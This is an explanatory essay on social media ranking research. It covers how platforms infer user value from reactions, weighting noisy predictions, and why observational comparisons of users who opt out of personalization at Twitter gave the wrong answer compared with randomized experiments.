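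The hidden value has three components: how much the user watches, how actively the user responds, and whether the response is positive or negative. The ranking score leaves out how actively the user responds, because a readiness to respond is evidence of preference only if the response is favourable. This is a sensible way to handle angry replies. The model uses several signals with an obvious direction, such as satisfaction surveys and negative feedback, to determine which end of the scale is good, rather than a single anchor with an assumed probability of value.

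Chang and colleagues found that the model predicted likes and dislikes better than YouTube's existing system but predicted completed views slightly worse. Both results are weak evidence about validity by the reasoning of the 2021 Twitter paper, since they measure how well the model predicts engagement. Chang and colleagues trained the model partly on survey responses but give no figures for how well it predicts them.

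In a 14-day live test, the new model raised YouTube's "primary viewer enjoyment metric" by 2.67%, with no notable change in the metrics meant to catch side effects. The paper does not define the enjoyment metric. If it comes from surveys, the test is good evidence that ranking by inferred value can improve what viewers report. If it is built from likes and viewing time, the metric has the weakness the Twitter researchers were trying to avoid.

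Two weeks is also a short time. According to an account that Cunningham and colleagues cite, when YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos some years earlier, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had recovered and risen above a comparison group's after three months. Like the Twitter model, the YouTube model treats behaviour as an imperfect measurement of something hidden. But its designers do not cite the Twitter paper, and their test does not show whether SLO is a good anchor.

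### Noisy predictions and strategic producers

Ranking relies on predicted reactions, and some reactions are harder to predict than others. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, worked out what this means for a weighted sum. They imagined a user and two items, one of which the user values more. They called a behaviour value-faithful to the extent that the user is more likely to do it with the better item. If prediction errors for different behaviours are independent, the weights most likely to put the better item first are proportional to:

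value-faithfulness / variance of the prediction

For example, suppose likes have a faithfulness of 0.6 and a variance of 0.3, and clicks have a faithfulness of 0.3 and a variance of 0.1. The best weights for likes and clicks are in the ratio 2 to 3, so clicks get more weight even though they are the poorer sign of value. The same applies to the anchor model's results. In that model, quoting a tweet is certain evidence of value, but a platform that can barely predict who will quote what should not let those predictions dominate its ranking.

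The people who post also respond to the weights. In the model, each of two producers can spend effort on attracting reactions without improving the post, for example by writing a clickbait headline. Both end up making the same effort, so their efforts cancel out and the user is no worse off. But the producers have wasted their effort, and would do better under weights that favour reactions that are hard to manipulate.

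The result for users depends on the assumption that an item's value is fixed. Leaked Facebook documents quoted in the paper suggest that content can get worse. According to the documents, political parties in Europe felt that a ranking change had forced them to be more negative. The researchers add that models of hidden value, including the 2021 one, typically cannot account for strategic behaviour, and that people who set weights by hand may handle it better. If Twitter had ranked by inferred value, with a reply scoring 0.93, producers would have had good reason to write posts designed to draw replies. Refitting the model would have corrected for this only if users who replied to those posts also pressed SLO more often.

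Milli, Pierson and Garg tested their formula on links shared on Facebook in 2017. They used what they call a simplified version of the anchor method, treating a "love" reaction as a sign of value and judging the other reactions by their correlation with it. By this measure, weights that allowed for noise produced more value than either weights based on faithfulness alone or Facebook's own weights, which counted every emoji reaction as five likes. The resulting rankings also contained less misinformation and more links to high-quality sites, although the formula was not designed to achieve either.

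The finding on value is partly circular, because correlations with "love" determine both the weights and the measure of success. The findings on misinformation and quality use fact-checks and expert ratings from outside the model, so they are closer to the evidence the 2021 paper lacked. But a particular reader may still not value an article from a reliable news site.

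## Comparing randomized experiments with users' own choices of settings

Live tests like YouTube's apply a change to randomly chosen users and not to others. Complaints about the lack of consent grew after researchers altered people's Facebook feeds to see whether more positive or negative posts would affect their moods. In 2022, Milli and colleagues tested whether platforms could replace some of these experiments with comparisons based on users' own choices of settings.

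Self-selection can distort a comparison between users who change a setting and those who don't, because the two groups may already have differed. This can happen even when people use the setting as intended, such as when someone turns off personalization because they dislike it.

### How the test works

For each feature in the study, Twitter had already assigned a small share of users at random to a control group or a treatment group. The control group never got the feature, whatever their settings. The treatment group got it by default but could opt out, and between 1% and 10% did.

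These records allow two estimates of the same effect. The experimental estimate compares the whole treatment group with the whole control group. The observational estimate leaves out the control group and compares users who kept the feature with users who opted out, as a platform without an experiment would have to do. Checking the observational estimate against the experimental one is called a within-study comparison.

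The difference between the two whole groups understates the feature's effect on those who use it, because some of the treatment group have opted out. Dividing by the share who kept the feature gives the effect on the treated (ATT):

ATT = (treatment group average − control group average) / share of treatment group who kept the feature

The division is valid only if having had the feature makes no difference to people once they have opted out.

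In a hypothetical example, 95% of users keep personalization, which raises their time on the platform from 20 minutes a day to 21. The other 5% opt out and spend 40 minutes a day. The control group averages 0.95 × 20 + 0.05 × 40 = 21 minutes, and the treatment group averages 0.95 × 21 + 0.05 × 40 = 21.95. Dividing the difference of 0.95 minutes by the share of users who keep personalization, also 0.95, gives the correct effect of +1 minute. Comparing users who keep personalization with those who opt out gives 21 − 40 = −19 minutes, which would lead a platform to conclude wrongly that personalization reduces time spent.

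### Four features at Twitter

Each of the four studies involved millions of users.

| Feature | Outcome | Observational estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Push notifications chosen by an algorithm | Minutes on Twitter | Wrong direction |
| Emails chosen by an algorithm, such as digests of missed activity | Minutes on Twitter | Wrong direction |
| Ranked timeline instead of a chronological one | Minutes on the timeline | Wrong direction |
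| Filter that hides low-quality notifications | Times a user blocked a stranger who had mentioned them | Right direction, but 2.5 to 5 times too large |

Minutes are not the same as value, but the test only needs an outcome that both methods can measure.

People switch between feeds, so for the timeline study Milli and colleagues kept only users who visited Twitter at least once in the period and used one kind of timeline throughout. Selecting people by what they did during an experiment can undo some of the balance that randomization creates. For example, if the ranked feed brings some occasional users back to Twitter, the treatment group will include them, but similar people in the control group who never visited will be excluded. This makes the experimental result a little less reliable than in the other three cases.

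Milli and colleagues tried four observational estimators. The simplest was the raw difference in averages between keepers and opt-outs. Exact matching compared each keeper with opt-outs who had the same three characteristics: whether the account was protected, whether it had a profile picture, and whether it accepted direct messages from anyone. Regression adjustment used data on the opt-outs to estimate how time or blocking varied with users' characteristics, then predicted what each keeper would have done without the feature. Inverse probability weighting gave more weight to opt-outs who resembled keepers.

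The last two methods used twelve characteristics, or covariates. Besides the three above, these were the account's age, how many tweets, followers and followed accounts it had, whether it was verified, whether it had location and personalized ads switched on, whether Twitter had restricted it for breaking the rules, and whether the user had marked their tweets as sensitive. Milli and colleagues chose them mainly to capture heavy use and a preference for privacy, either of which could affect both whether users opted out and how much time they spent on Twitter.

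The adjustments did not correct the estimates, even though weighting left keepers and opt-outs less than 0.1 SD apart on almost every covariate, which researchers usually accept as balanced. The two groups probably differed in a variable that Twitter had not included. One candidate is recent time on Twitter, which is not among the twelve covariates even though three of the four outcomes measure time. A lifetime count of tweets is a poor substitute, because someone can read for hours without posting.

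### Two explanations and a "Catch-22"

Milli and colleagues give two possible reasons why people who opted out of personalization spent more time on Twitter. The people who bother to change settings may be "power users", who use Twitter a lot whatever feed they have. Or a minority of users may prefer Twitter without personalization and spend more time there once they have turned it off, in which case the setting works as intended. The researchers adjusted for several signs of heavy use but still could not rule out the first explanation. They are less sure about the quality filter, but suggest that people who turn it off may get more low-quality notifications in the first place.

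The second explanation leads to what the paper calls a "Catch-22". Platforms give users control partly because nobody understands users well enough to choose for them. But a fair comparison of users who opt out with users who don't requires that same understanding, because it has to account for everything that affects both the choice and the outcome. If people opt out to get a better experience, and a better experience makes them stay longer, then their preferences are a confounder that Twitter has no direct record of.

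Manoel Horta Ribeiro made two objections in a March 2022 blog post, *Comments on "Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms"*, after corresponding with Milli. The first was that active users have more chances to opt out, so time on Twitter affects the choice as well as being affected by it. Horta Ribeiro proposed splitting the record of each user who opted out at the date of the change, finding users who had not opted out but had been equally active before that date, and comparing the two groups afterwards. Horta Ribeiro wrongly describes the observational study as comparing users who did not opt out with the control group, but the objection does not depend on this.

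Milli and colleagues point out that people who never opt out have no date of change, and so no "week before" to measure. A researcher could probably get around this by giving each person who keeps personalization the date on which a similar user opted out. A bigger problem is that matching on past activity addresses only the power-user explanation. Suppose two people each spend 20 minutes a day on Twitter with personalization. The first would spend 19 minutes without it and keeps it, while the second would spend 25 without it and opts out. Their past activity matches, but comparing them afterwards would suggest that personalization reduces use by 5 minutes a day (20 − 25), when it increases the first person's use by 1 minute (20 − 19).

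Horta Ribeiro's second objection was, correctly, that causal inference does not require a good prediction of who will opt out. Assigning people by coin toss works so well because nobody can predict the toss. In the post's simulation, a single trait plus random noise determined each user's choice. With enough noise, the trait predicted the choice barely better than guessing, yet a regression still recovered the true effect of 0.5.

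But the regression included the trait, and a platform may not have measured the relevant traits. The simulation also may not contain a confounder. The published formula multiplies the trait by a random number that averages zero. If the code draws a new number for each user, the trait has no effect on the average outcome, and a comparison that ignored the trait would also be correct.

Milli and colleagues seem to have accepted the logical point. Horta Ribeiro quoted them as saying that observational inference requires an adequate model "for predicting user behavior". In their May 2022 version, they refer instead to a model of "the user or their preferences", describe the tension as "not a formal contradiction", and thank Horta Ribeiro for a discussion that refined the exposition. Their remaining claim is a practical one, that platforms rarely know enough about their users to justify such comparisons.

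### Whether better data would help

The best evidence for matching on past behaviour comes from a Facebook study, Eckles and Bakshy's *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects* (2017). In a randomized experiment, seeing a friend's post of a link made people 6.8 times as likely to share it, while the unadjusted observational estimate was 28.5 times. Adjusting for age and gender made only a modest difference. Also adjusting for how often each person had recently shared links from the same website lowered the estimate to 8.9, and a model with more than 3,700 past behaviours lowered it to 7.4. Twitter's twelve covariates look more like account details such as age and gender, which changed the estimate little, than like a record of closely related behaviour.

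Observational estimates can be wrong even when they draw on a detailed record of each user. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) compared 663 Facebook advertising experiments with observational estimates that used more than 5,000 facts about each user, including recent activity related to the campaign. For outcomes late in the buying process, such as purchases, the median increase from advertising was 5% in the experiments and 24% under the better of two observational methods. For early outcomes, such as page views, the figures were 29% and 83%.

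In these cases Facebook's advertising system, not the user, determined who saw an advertisement. Gordon and colleagues attribute the difficulty to missing data about the auctions that select advertisements, since platforms typically do not keep those data. A choice made by a machine can therefore be just as hard to reconstruct as one made by a user.

A newer study, Young and Dillon's *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (2026), is closer to the Twitter case. Young and Dillon examined a Windows feature that Microsoft had switched on for a random group of devices, while other users could turn it on themselves. About 4.5% of the second group had done so, and those who did tended to be heavier users. Young and Dillon think this is partly because people who used their devices more had more chances to see the option, which is Horta Ribeiro's point applied to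 opting in.

Careful adjustment reproduced the experimental result for a general measure of device performance, but not for the outcome that the feature was meant to change. Even the best observational estimates showed a fall of 54% in that outcome, against 43% in the experiment. Young and Dillon suspect a missing confounder, because their data on users and devices barely predicted this outcome among those who opted in.

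Without the experiment, Microsoft would have had trouble knowing which estimate to trust. A standard check measures how strong a missing confounder would have to be to reduce the estimated effect to zero. On this check, the biased estimate looked more robust than the accurate one because its estimated effect was larger. The biased estimate would still have been good enough for a company that only needed to know whether a feature helps or harms, but three of the Twitter estimates got even the direction of the effect wrong.

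### Evidence from X's feed

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) also helps to decide between the two explanations of the Twitter results. The researchers recruited American users through the polling firm YouGov in the summer of 2023. They paid participants to use either the ranked or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. The 24% of participants who had been using the chronological feed before the study already used X slightly more often than the rest, which matches the pattern at Twitter.

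When Gauthier and colleagues moved some of these chronological users to the ranked feed, those users' engagement rose by 0.14 SD relative to those who stayed. If the chronological feed had caused their heavy use, the ranked feed should have reduced it. The result therefore favours the power-user explanation, at least for the timeline. The evidence is not conclusive, because the study measured engagement by survey and a minority may use X more without ranking despite the average increase. Moving people from the ranked to the chronological feed lowered engagement by 0.06 SD, which could be due to chance.

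The experiment also bears on the assumption that a feature has no lasting effect on people who opt out. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative political activists. Those who switched from ranked to chronological kept following much the same kinds of accounts as users who stayed on the ranked feed. No participant made both switches, so the study did not directly observe people finding accounts through ranking and keeping them after leaving it. That is still the natural interpretation, since people follow an account until they choose to stop.

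Milli and colleagues recognized that a setting could have effects that last after a user turns it off. For example, friend suggestions could help someone build a network that remains once the suggestions are off. They did not expect this problem in their own four cases, but that now looks too confident for the timeline. A person who leaves the ranked feed probably still follows some accounts they found through it, so their chronological feed differs from that of someone who never had ranking.

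The effect on the experimental estimate is small, though, because so few people opted out. If the feature leaves each opt-out spending δ extra minutes, then:

error in the ATT = δ × share who opted out / share who kept the feature

If 2 of the opt-outs' 40 minutes in the earlier example are a lasting effect of personalization, the experimental estimate becomes about 1.1 minutes instead of 1. The observational estimate is affected far more, because the full 2 minutes count towards its error. Lasting effects therefore give platforms another reason to distrust comparisons with opt-outs.

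If people in the control group had used the feature before the experiment, they would have kept the accounts they had found through it. The experiment would then have measured the effect of removing the feature, which may be smaller than the effect of introducing it.

### Effects that spread between users

Even a perfect experiment of this kind measures only the effect of changing one person's feature while almost everyone else's stays the same. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, argue that this can be a poor guide to a platform's effect on society. A user with a chronological feed still sees posts that friends shared after finding them through ranking, so the control group is partly exposed to the algorithm. Bak-Coleman and colleagues expect this and other interactions between users to make experiments underestimate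 effects in most cases, though not all.

Their clearest example is a Facebook experiment on voting, in which users saw a message that let them tell friends they had voted. The message led to about 60,000 extra votes directly and another 280,000 through friends. Counting only the votes of people who saw the message would have missed most of the effect.

This means the Twitter experiments can estimate how much less time a user would spend on Twitter if that person alone lost the ranked feed, but not what would happen if Twitter abolished ranking for everyone. People might then post different things, which would change what others read. The observational comparison has the same problem, because users who keep the ranked feed and users who opt out also share a network. Bak-Coleman and colleagues recommend assigning whole groups of connected people to the same condition, which platforms already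 do in some of their tests. This captures more of the effects that spread between users, but the results are less precise because there are fewer groups than people.

### Experiments that users agree to join

The X experiment shows that researchers can randomize a feed with consent and without the platform's help, by assigning participants to settings that X already offers. But the researchers mostly had to rely on participants to report whether they had kept to the assigned feed, and about 85% said they had. They also had thousands of participants rather than Twitter's millions.

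Volunteers may also differ from other users, and may behave differently because they know they are in a study. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) presents its approach as avoiding both problems. It reports an experiment on 1% of the users of a platform called TipTop, who did not know they were taking part and had agreed to such tests only by accepting the terms and conditions. Experimenting on users in this way may well give less biased results, but critics of platform experiments object to this practice.

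Researchers could also run experiments on platforms with open technology. In *Open Platform Field Experiments*, Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026) describe how they could use Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds, apps and moderation services. A researcher could offer people a feed, randomize how it ranks posts and study what they do on a working network, without needing the company's permission. The paper's example is a design rather than a completed experiment, and results from Bluesky would not show how X's ranking affects X's users.

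*Adaptive Experimentation When You Can't Experiment* (2024) discusses another approach, in which a platform randomizes encouragement and leaves the choice to the user. Suppose Twitter reminded a random half of its users that they could turn off personalization, and this raised the share who did so from 5% to 15%. If average time on Twitter fell by 0.1 minutes, the estimated effect of opting out would be a loss of 0.1 / 0.10 = 1 minute for each person the reminder persuaded. This calculation has the same form as the ATT and does not require Twitter to know why anyone opted out. It assumes that the reminder affects time on Twitter only by changing the setting, which would be false if the message itself brought people back to the app. The result applies only to people who respond to reminders, and they may be quite unlike the power users who found the setting on their own.
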